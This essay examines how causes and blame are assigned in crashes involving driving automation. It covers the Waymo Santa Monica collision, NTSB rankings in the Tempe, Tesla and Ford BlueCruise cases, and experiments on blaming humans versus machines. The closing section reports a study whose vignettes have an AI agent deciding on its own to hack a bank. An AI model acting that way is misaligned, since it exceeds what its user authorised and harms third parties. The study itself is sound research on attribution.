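At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

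The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was within the limit when it collided with her. Its speed also doesn't show that it had been speeding in the slower zone, because a car leaving that zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with gentle acceleration.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It said that, by its model, a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph, and that the difference demonstrated the software's safety benefit. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but gave no impact speed.

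If Waymo's account is right, the system detected the girl, the brakes worked, and no component failed in the way the labelling software failed in Tempe. Outcome dependence is clear, since she would not have been hurt if she had stayed by her car. But there is no failure to test for failure dependence unless the speed itself was one, and that depends on how fast a car should go past a line of stopped vehicles outside a school.

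Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo made the wrong comparison. A careful and competent driver would have seen the school drop-off and adjusted before any child appeared, and a child emerging from between vehicles is an ordinary event at that hour. Waymo's model can't test this because it only begins when the child is visible. Koopman makes a related point in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers, but old drivers have much better safety records.

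Koopman doesn't say what speed would have been careful enough, but Waymo's figures allow an estimate. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, the square is only 15² = 225, so the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her.

The attentive human in Waymo's model brakes later, so that driver would have needed to approach more slowly to stop in time. With a response time of half a second to a second and braking at 8.3 m/s², an approach speed of 13 or 14 mph would have been low enough. Slowing by three or four mph beforehand would have helped the girl more than Waymo's faster reaction did. These estimates assume she came into view at the same distance from the car. A slower car would also have been further back when she ran out, but that would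 have been luck, as with the speeding train that reached a spot just as a tree fell.

The verdict depends on which human driver the car has to match. It did well compared with an attentive driver at the same speed, and probably even better compared with the drivers who actually use such streets. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones and many people don't (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). But the car did worse than a driver who passes a school queue at 13 mph. It was going 17 mph, which was 8 mph below the limit. That may have been a precaution, though neither Waymo's post nor the NTSB's report explains it.

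The car would probably pass under RSS as well, if it braked as soon as it could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a child hidden behind a parked car, and let an approaching car assume that the child won't run out. However, they tie such assumptions to the place and the conditions, and say that on a typical residential street pedestrians have priority and drivers must be cautious. A regulator could use the same framework to require cars to expect running children near a school at drop-off time, and the car might then fail.

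Both federal inquiries began within days. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The evaluation covers about 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software. It also examines how they behave around school zones, whether they obey posted speed limits and what this car did after the impact. This is much closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. When the NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not named a probable cause.

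The two agencies' early accounts differ on whether the SUV was double-parked. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby, while the NTSB, which had video, placed the SUV in the queue for the stop sign. The difference matters because a double-parked car outside a school is a strong hint that a child is about to get out, while a car waiting at a stop sign is a weaker one. However, a crossing guard and other children were also in the area.

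### Who chooses the comparison

Waymo reported that its car outperformed a model of a human driver, but Waymo had built the car, the model and the simulator used to compare them. Outsiders therefore have good reason to be wary of the result. Volvo's and Uber's simulations of the Tempe crash raised the same problem.

Waymo had published its model of a human driver years before the Santa Monica crash, so it can't have designed the model to favor itself in that case. The model also sets a high standard, since no real driver is always attentive. For the Chandler study, an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or how the work would be used. Scanlon and colleagues ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

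These precautions make it less likely that Waymo rigged the results, but they don't address Koopman's objection, which is to the choice of question. Even if the company runs the comparison honestly, starting it when the danger appears means it can't penalise a car for arriving too fast.

The same feature affects Waymo's internal testing, which also uses the attentive-driver model as a pass mark for new software, in a programme with more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a release that braked earlier than the previous one in some situations and had more simulated collisions. The earlier braking also altered when the human model began its evasive action, which changed the benchmark too. The release still passed, and Waymo made no further changes. That may have been the right decision, since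 the new behaviour was more cautious, but a pass mark that changes with the software is hard for outsiders to interpret.

Crash rates on real roads avoid this problem because slowing early and reacting quickly both lower them. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. On its safety page, Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. This is much better evidence than the simulations provide that the cars are safer for pedestrians overall, although Waymo again did the counting. But the average driver is an easier benchmark than a careful one, and a low crash rate can't show that the car took enough care in a particular incident.

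For a single crash, the practical remedy is to let someone outside the company choose the starting point. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB already has footage from the car and a school camera, which may show when she first came into view. Its investigators could run the attentive-driver model from 17, 15 and 13 mph and publish all three results.

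## How the NTSB ranks causes when a person and a system both failed

The NTSB sums up a completed crash investigation in a few sentences that name a probable cause and, usually, some contributing factors. In the United States, these sentences are the nearest thing to an official verdict on a crash involving driving automation. The NTSB doesn't intend them to divide fault, though readers often take them that way.

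The NTSB's full reports present the facts and then an analysis, which starts with the causes investigators ruled out. In the 2024 San Antonio crash, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped car, and investigators ruled out the weather, the road, the Ford's mechanical condition and driver intoxication. The analysis leads to numbered findings. The joint report on San Antonio and the Philadelphia crash eight days later has 20. The board's members then adopt the statement that ranks the causes and make recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar crash. A member can attach a personal statement, as one did after the Tempe crash.

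The NTSB states in its reports that it "does not assign fault or blame", and under its regulations it does not investigate to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Companies whose products are under scrutiny can take part in its investigations, as Ford did in both 2024 investigations. Federal law forbids using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident, so neither a family suing a carmaker nor the carmaker can put the probable-cause statement before a jury. As worded, the ban does not apply to criminal trials.

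### Five fatal crashes

In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial driving automation, hit a lorry's trailer in Williston, Florida. In 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a roadside barrier in Mountain View, California. The table lists these crashes alongside Tempe and the two Ford crashes.

| Crash | Victim | Operator's conduct | System's limitation | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
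|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The Tesla's driver, who was also the operator | Inattentive; the car sensed his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Could not recognise a lorry crossing its path | The lorry driver's failure to yield, with the Tesla driver's inattention | A design that let the driver disengage for long periods |
| Mountain View, 2018 | The Tesla's driver, who was also the operator | Playing a game on his phone | Steered out of its lane towards the barrier | Autopilot's steering, with the driver's failure to respond | Weak monitoring of the driver |
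| Tempe, 2018 | A pedestrian, impaired and crossing outside a crosswalk | Looking at her phone | Never recognised a pedestrian; held back hard braking | The operator's failure to watch the road and the system | Uber's risk assessment, oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing; Arizona's weak oversight of testing |
| San Antonio, 2024 | The driver of a stopped Honda, who was drunk | Looking at the navigation screen | Did not respond to a stationary car | The Ford driver's failure to respond, through distraction and overreliance | The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's location |
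| Philadelphia, 2024 | Two drivers, one with a broken-down car and one who had stopped to help | Drunk, probably on her phone, and about 27 mph over the limit | Detected a stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact and did not brake; allowed the excess speed | The Ford driver's failure to respond, through impairment, distraction and overreliance | Her speed; Ford's poor integration of speed control with the automation |

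In all five crashes, the NTSB's probable cause included the failure of the person responsible for watching the road to do so. The NTSB has been much less consistent about the automation, and included the system's own behaviour in the probable cause only at Mountain View. That may be because Autopilot steered the car out of its lane there, whereas in the other four crashes the system failed to respond to something in its way.

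The NTSB's ranking of a victim's conduct has depended partly on whether the victim was inside or outside the automated car. At Williston and Mountain View, the operator died, so the NTSB included the victim's own inattention in the probable cause. The Tempe pedestrian and the Honda's driver were outside the automated car, and the NTSB listed their part in the crashes as contributing. It did not rank the conduct of the two men who died in Philadelphia.

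The NTSB doesn't always rank the conduct of people outside the car lower, though. In its 2017 report on Williston, it included the lorry driver's failure to yield in the probable cause. The Tempe pedestrian also failed to yield, since Arizona law requires people crossing between junctions to give way to vehicles, but the NTSB listed her crossing only as a contributing factor. Both moved into the path of a car whose software didn't respond and whose operator wasn't looking, so it is hard to find a causal reason for the difference.

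### Why the Honda had stopped

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Honda's driver, a 56-year-old man, died. His blood alcohol was about four times Texas's legal limit for driving, high enough to make an occasional drinker lose consciousness. He also had heart disease.

The NTSB could not tell whether the Honda had lost power, run out of fuel or stopped for some other reason. The car's transmission was stuck in a driving gear after the crash, and its fuel tank had a crack that the impact had probably made. The NTSB therefore wrote only that the driver's impairment "could have contributed".

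The speed control in Ford's BlueCruise normally slows the car for traffic ahead, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford worried that braking needlessly at high speed could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

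Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such cut-off for vehicles. But it needed a high level of confidence from the radar and camera together, and Ford told investigators it would not expect systems of that generation to reach that level for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. The NTSB agreed that the situation was probably beyond those systems' capabilities.

By the same-inputs check, the man's drinking contributed nothing to the failure of the Ford's systems. If a sober driver's engine had died in the same spot, with the same lights left on, the radar and camera would have received the same signals, the Ford would still have been above 65 mph, and its systems would have been just as unlikely to brake. The failure did depend on the Honda being stationary, but the reason it was stationary made no difference.

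The Honda driver's drinking could have contributed to the crash only by affecting whether the car's lights were on. A drunk driver might well forget to switch them on, and Ford's manual warns that emergency braking may miss vehicles without tail lights at night. Although neither the Ford's driver nor a witness remembered seeing any lights, the physical evidence suggests that some were on. Police video shows the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicates that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

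The Philadelphia crash is close to the comparison an investigator would want. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and another driver had parked his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. Neither car had stopped because its driver was impaired, yet a Mach-E running the same software version didn't brake for them either. The match is imperfect because the road curved and another car had just swerved out of the way, which may have given the Ford's sensors less time.

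The Ford's own speed did affect the system's chances in Philadelphia, but not in San Antonio. The limit in San Antonio was 70 mph, so a driver obeying it would still have been above the cut-off, and the driver's extra 5 mph made no difference to whether the speed control would respond to a stationary car. The limit in Philadelphia was 45 mph. At that speed the cut-off would not have applied, and the car would have been within the range in which independent testers had found that its emergency braking worked well. The NTSB concluded that the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at that speed. The Philadelphia operator's speeding therefore made the system's failure more likely, which is failure dependence on the operator's conduct.

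The Honda's position still mattered to the outcome. If the car had been on the shoulder, its driver would have lived. A sober driver might have been able to get it there, depending on why it stopped, so the NTSB's caution seems right.

Better emergency braking could also have saved him. A federal standard that covers most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to activate for stationary vehicles at up to about 90 mph, including at night, and to avoid hitting them at up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car must start braking at least 146 feet away to stop in time from 62 mph. A car doing 74 mph that began to brake at the same distance would hit at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to under 1%. The standard doesn't specify how much a car going faster than 62 mph must slow down, so the 74 mph example is an estimate of what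 such a system could do, not something the law will guarantee.

### The driver who swerved clear

A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze reached the Honda shortly before the Ford did. She estimated she was driving 65 to 70 mph, and she was controlling her speed manually because her car had no cruise control. She changed lanes to the right faster than usual, narrowly missed the Honda, and saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later.

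Her escape is useful evidence about the Ford's driver, because she met the same obstacle on the same road at nearly the same speed. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. The NTSB also concluded from her account that her car had not been directly in front of his, where it could have blocked his view of the Honda until the last moment. If he had been watching, he would very probably have had time to at least start braking or swerving.

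She is only one driver, and she was already preparing to take the next exit on the right, which may have made the swerve easier. Her account also shows that the Honda was hard to deal with even for an attentive driver. Drivers don't expect a stopped car in light traffic at night, and the main clue that it isn't moving is how fast it grows in the windscreen.

The larger problem with the comparison is that she was driving by hand. Her case shows what an attentive driver could do, which supports the finding that the Ford driver's inattention was a but-for cause, but it can't show why he was inattentive. To learn that, an investigator has to compare drivers who use automation with drivers who don't.

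### Automation complacency

The NTSB cites on-road studies in which people handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, when using partial automation than when driving by hand. In one study, drivers did considerably more of this with a newer version of a carmaker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one. Laboratory studies of other kinds of automation, which the NTSB reviewed after the Tempe crash, similarly found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail.

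Improving the automation can make supervision worse, because drivers learn from uneventful trips to pay less attention. A driver looks away on a quiet, straight road, nothing happens, and looking away again becomes a little easier. After thousands of miles, the driver has good evidence that the system works on this kind of road, but very little experience of the rare situation in which it doesn't.

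Design affects how inattentive drivers become. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. Other research found that drivers stay more engaged when a system lets them share the steering and keeps to the middle of the lane less precisely. These differences between designs would be hard to explain if inattention came only from the driver.

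As a safeguard against inattention, Ford had fitted a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes. The car gave an alert if the driver looked away for five seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

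The San Antonio driver's final five seconds went like this:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The timer never got past 1.6 seconds. Each look at the screen was also within the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend. The danger came from the pattern of repeated looks, which the timer could not detect. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, uses a stricter rule. It counts looks away from the road as distraction if they add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. His 0.4-second glances at the road would not have reset it.

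However, a better timer might not have saved him. The car had already alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He looked up, then went back to the screen. He was looking away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The NTSB concluded from the two alerts, the very short glances and signs that the driver understood how BlueCruise worked that his distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The inference is reasonable, but people also stare at navigation screens when driving by hand, and he declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. Studies of groups can show that automation raises the rate of inattention, but not that this man would have been watching the road without it. The inference is weaker in the Philadelphia case because the operator's estimated blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams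 per decilitre, about twice the legal threshold, which might have been enough to explain her failure to respond.

### The dispute over Tempe

The argument about the Tempe ranking, which put the operator's failure to monitor first, also centres on complacency. The NTSB traced all three of Uber's contributing failings to the company's "inadequate safety culture", then listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight as "further factors".

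The NTSB concluded that Uber's safety culture had created the conditions for the operator's long distraction. The company had no safety division and no corporate safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage.

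Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the outcome but added his own statement. He thought the crash was predictable and criticised almost everyone involved, including NHTSA. He wrote that the pedestrian had chosen to cross a divided highway in the dark, well away from a crosswalk, with about ten times a therapeutic dose of methamphetamine in her body. He expected some readers to call this victim-blaming, and answered that "everyone has some responsibility for intentional acts regarding their own safety".

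That may well be true, but it is a claim about responsibility, which the NTSB's rules keep out of its investigations. Landsberg also put these remarks under the heading "Pedestrian Inattention", which goes further than the board did, since its investigators had no evidence that anything had distracted her. He supported his point with figures showing that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in darkness and over 70% away from junctions. Those figures show that she was taking a known risk, but equally that Uber should have expected to meet someone crossing as she did.

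*Death By Uber 4*, by Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, is the most detailed criticism of the ranking. Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but finds its conclusion astonishing. The board had written that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that Uber had given its operator this task without effective safeguards. Green argues that if inattention was the normal result of the conditions, the cause lies with whoever set them.

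He suspects that "probable cause" in practice means the last human action before the crash, and he notes that the Tempe report does not formally define the term. He cites a review of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, which found that the cause was a person in 26 of them. But he points out that the board didn't apply even this rule consistently. The pedestrian and the software were both acting as close to the moment of impact as the operator was, yet the ranked statement lists the pedestrian only as a contributing factor and omits the software's failure.

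Green bases his own ranking on who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. He puts Uber and the pedestrian first because Uber had months to act and the pedestrian could have waited on the median for as long as she liked. He denies that this blames the victim, because he treats cause and blame as separate.

Green maintains that most normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian even if they had been looking, so the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". This contradicts the NTSB's estimate that an attentive driver could have stopped in time, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If Green is right, the operator's inattention was not a cause, but Uber's failure to keep her attentive would hardly have mattered either. The case against Uber would then have to rest on its software and its decisions about braking. Green's argument about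 complacency is stronger if the NTSB was right that attention would have made a difference.

He also calls complacency a circular explanation: the operator crashed because she was complacent, and investigators know she was complacent because she crashed. As a complaint about the label this has some force. But the NTSB had better evidence than the crash, since video showed her looking down for long periods earlier in the same trip. And the general claim that reliable automation reduces vigilance is testable, because researchers can vary how often a system fails and measure what people miss. (The exclamation "Automation complacency!", which Green quotes as the NTSB report's own view, comes from Landsberg's personal statement.)

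The board's choice has some justification, because streaming a television show against company rules is different from letting one's attention drift. The NTSB later distinguished unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Hours of uneventful monitoring make unintentional disengagement almost inevitable and intentional misuse more tempting, but most people would still call the misuse a choice. That is a reason to criticise the operator, but it is less clear why it should raise her rank in a statement meant to identify causes.

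Another reply to Green is that the board's practice is close to what Green wants, since it puts the person in the probable cause and then asks organisations to change. The board issued six recommendations after the Tempe crash: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle agencies and one to Uber. It did not recommend that operators pay attention or that pedestrians use crosswalks. Its six new recommendations after the Ford crashes went to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. In the announcement of those recommendations (NTSB, 2026), the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that manufacturers and federal regulators must make these systems safe.

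The reply is only partial, because the recommendations don't address Green's worry that most readers will remember only the probable cause, and they aren't binding. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers for better ways of detecting whether drivers were engaged, and it still rates one company's response as unacceptable.

### What the ranks measure

Comparing the two Ford crashes is a fair test of what the ranks mean, because both involved the same model of car and the same software, and the same investigators covered them in one report.

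In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the vehicle as a contributing factor. In the Philadelphia crash, it does not rank that inability and instead lists Ford's failure to tie the automation to its speed-limiting feature. It also lists the Honda's location in a travel lane as a contributing factor in San Antonio, but not the location of the Elantra and the Prius in Philadelphia, which were also in a travel lane at night. Yet neither crash would have happened without both a stopped car in the lane and an inattentive driver.

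The ranks therefore do not measure how much a factor changed the chance of harm. They seem to reflect how far it departed from what people expect. A drunk man stopped on a motorway seems abnormal enough to mention, while a driver helping with a breakdown does not. Driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone is so unusual that it draws attention away from the braking system's limits. This may even help with writing recommendations, since it highlights what someone could reasonably change. But it brings a standard of proper conduct into a statement that officially assigns no blame.

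The ranks also do not measure failure dependence. The Tempe pedestrian's crossing and the Honda's location are both ranked "contributing", regardless of what effect either had on the software. An analyst coding these factors from the ranked statements alone could tell that each victim's position mattered to the outcome, but not whether the system would have failed anyway.

The ranks don't measure shares of fault, so a reader can't assume that the probable cause accounts for more than half of it and the contributing factors for the rest. The NTSB also uses the terms loosely in public. In its news release on the Ford crashes, it said that the drivers' overreliance "contributed" to both, although its report includes overreliance in the probable cause.

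When the board ranks a factor, it has examined that factor and judged that it helped cause the crash. This judgment is useful because the investigators had evidence that outsiders usually lack, and they also list what they ruled out. The absence of a rank is much weaker evidence that a factor played no part. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact and the car still did not brake, but a reader has to go to the analysis to learn this.

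## Experiments on blame: automated agents against human ones

The NTSB's rankings seem to depend partly on how far each factor departed from what people expect. Psychologists have tested how people assign blame to humans and machines, mostly with short invented stories. They tell participants how a crash or a crime happened, change a detail between groups, and ask for ratings of blame or cause. The experimenter controls the story, so a reliable difference in ratings between the groups shows how that detail affects people's judgement.

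### What people are judging

One account of what goes into a blame rating is the path model, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues set out in 2014. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, use it as the starting point for an experiment that Malle helped to run. Applied to the warehouse's shift supervisor, the model has people ask roughly these questions:

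1. **Causality.** Did she cause the collision, or let it happen?
2. **Intention.** Did she do so on purpose? If so, people look at her reasons, and good ones reduce the blame.
3. **Obligation.** If it was not on purpose, was it her job to prevent it?
4. **Capacity.** Could she have foreseen the collision and stopped it?

Only the question about causality measures causal judgement alone. Suppose two supervisors fail to stop a carrier, one because she was chatting and the other because her screen had frozen. Stopping the carrier would have prevented the collision in both cases, but most people would blame the supervisor with the frozen screen much less. A blame rating therefore combines a causal judgement with judgements about duty and ability, and an investigator can't extract the causal part from the rating.

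The questions fit machines less well, because it is unclear what it would mean for a pallet carrier to have an intention or an obligation. People still blame machines, however. Stojilović and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people mean this blame literally, but think the issue still needs a dedicated study.

### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about cars with a main driver and a back-up driver, who monitors the main driver and steps in to correct errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine, so the arrangements included ones like Tesla's Autopilot, which drives while a person monitors it, and Toyota's Guardian, which monitors a human driver and can override them.

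In every story in the main experiments, the car killed a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the back-up driver steers into the pedestrian, so only the back-up driver errs. In a "missed intervention", the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the back-up driver does nothing, so both err. Participants rated the human and the machine (or its manufacturer) from 0 to 100.

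When only one driver erred, participants mostly blamed that driver. The error added 64 points to a driver's rating in one study and 58 in another, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was human or a machine. When both erred, the human got the higher rating in all five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Online workers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Online workers | 382 | 17.5 |
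| 3. Online workers, with a choice between killing one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Online workers, with stories that looked like news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Nationally representative US sample, with the same articles | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Studies 1 to 3 pool ratings of blame and of causal responsibility, while studies 4 and 5 asked only about blame.

The gap arose largely because participants blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human. In study 1, the machine made the same mistake each time, but it scored 68 in a car with two machine drivers, 57 as the main driver with a human back-up, and 53 as the back-up to a human. In study 2, a machine scored 76 when it drove alone and between 49 and 60 when it shared control with a human.

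The national sample is the best guide to how the American public would react, and the gap in that sample is small, with a margin of error from about 1 to 4 points. Study 4 used the same articles and found a gap four times as large among online workers, so the result seems to depend heavily on who takes part. The direction was fairly consistent within the national sample, where 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more.

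Awad and colleagues leave the reason open. They suggest that people may see voluntary human acts as better explanations than physical events, or may be unsure whether a machine can deserve blame. They are more confident that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, and conclude that federal regulators may need to set safety standards for these cars instead of leaving it to the courts. They point out that before the 1960s, people blamed drivers for crashes, and carmakers had little reason to design cars that protected occupants until regulation required it.

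A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that conclusion. Jurors also hear evidence, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, none of which happened in this study. An experiment with mock jurors, published in November 2026, is more relevant to what a jury would do.

### The same mistake in separate stories

In other experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), each participant read several stories about crashes in which either a human driver or an automated car made the mistake. The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317. Participants in both studies blamed the automated car more overall, although in the second study the difference was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

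The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more than whether a human or a machine was driving. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in blame between humans and machines may seem small on that scale.

Participants thought a mistake slightly more likely when a machine was driving. This counts against an explanation the researchers had considered, that people blame machines more because they expect machines to drive better. People may still hold machines to a higher standard while expecting them to fall short of it, but the data could neither confirm nor rule this out.

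Liu and Du (2021) studied cars that share control with a human driver, using stories in which either the automation or the human caused a crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human driver who caused a crash. They also judged crashes caused by the automation to be more severe, whether the victim was injured or died, and thought the victims of those crashes should receive more compensation.

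The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings. That looks doubtful, because *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 people, found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors. The wording of the stories may be part of the explanation. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du described the automation's error as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". A malfunction sounds like a defect that someone should have fixed, while most drivers have been inattentive at some time.

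### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared. Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same car, each of whom could have corrected the other's error. Franklin and colleagues compared a human in one story with a machine in another, each acting alone.

Edmond Awad helped run both sets of experiments, and their results can both be true. Suppose people would give a machine driving alone 70 points of blame for a mistake and a human driving alone 65. If the two share a car, people might reduce the machine's score to 55 because the human should have caught its error, and leave the human's at 65. The machine would then get more blame than the human when each drives alone, but less when they share a car.

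Blame also depends on what happens in the incident. Zhang and colleagues presented 206 people with six road incidents, with either a human or an automated system driving. The automated system got more blame in five of them. The human driver got more in the sixth, in which a car passed a stopped bus and pedestrians stepped out from in front of the bus.

The researchers suspected that people expect human drivers to work out that passengers may cross after getting off a bus, and expect machines to react faster. They tested this on another 200 people by varying the warning signs in a story. In the version with strong signs, a pedestrian at the kerb faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the version with weak signs, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards into the road. Participants blamed the human driver more than the machine when the signs were strong, and the machine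 more when they were weak. The effect was small and only just reached statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating.

If it holds up, it could distort judgements about cases like the Santa Monica collision, because people who don't expect machines to anticipate danger would tend to excuse the weakness Koopman criticised there.

How much people know about a crash also affects how they assign blame. Stojilović and colleagues gave 2,647 people a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy junction between another car and either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving car. At first, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more, 64 points against 60. They then learned five more things, such as whether the driver or system could have foreseen the crash and whether it had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 73, and the difference between human and machine disappeared.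 People may therefore blame machines more partly because they lack facts, which is a reason to distrust first reactions to early news reports.

### A user, an AI and a hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked the same question about software agents instead of cars. They ran five online experiments in the UK and the US, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user gives an AI system an instruction and the AI hacks bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for cause, blame and ability to foresee the harm. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

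The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself:

- **Low agency (misuse).** The user tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a named bank.
- **Medium agency.** The user asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.
- **High agency.** The user only mentions wanting money for a political campaign. The AI decides by itself to acquire money and influence, and hacks the bank to do so.

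In the low-agency story, participants rated the user 82 for cause and the AI 62. In the medium-agency story, they rated the user 51 and the AI 80. The high-agency scores were almost the same as the medium ones, even though the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method. Participants seem to have based their ratings on who chose the criminal method.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Combining it with the second experiment shows how people judged a human and an AI in the same role:

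| Role in the story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on that order | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

The human scored higher in every role, by 13 to 26 points for cause and 20 to 40 points for blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as more autonomous. A person told to rob a bank can refuse, while an AI given the same order may seem unable to. The path model makes blame depend on what someone could have done instead, so if they are right, the extra blame is not simply prejudice against humans. The higher scores for cause are harder to justify, since the hacking emptied the same accounts either way.

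Carro and Lagnado's stories are separate, as in Franklin and colleagues' experiments, but here the human was judged more harshly, probably because the stories describe a deliberate crime instead of a driving error. Stojilović and colleagues found that learning a crash was intentional raised blame by 12 points for a human driver but only 6 for a self-driving car, although they call this difference negligible. Results about deliberate acts may not apply to accidents, so Carro and Lagnado's findings are more relevant to misuse than to a carrier that fails to see someone.

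The last two experiments added parties to the story. In one, the AI's developer had either ignored a danger revealed by a safety test or failed to run a safety test. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user in the low-agency story, and about as causal as the AI in the medium-agency story. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's.

The final experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency story, the user's score for cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and participants were not asked to divide a fixed total. An investigator who describes a system in more detail may therefore make the person look less responsible, even if the detail reveals nothing new about how the harm happened.

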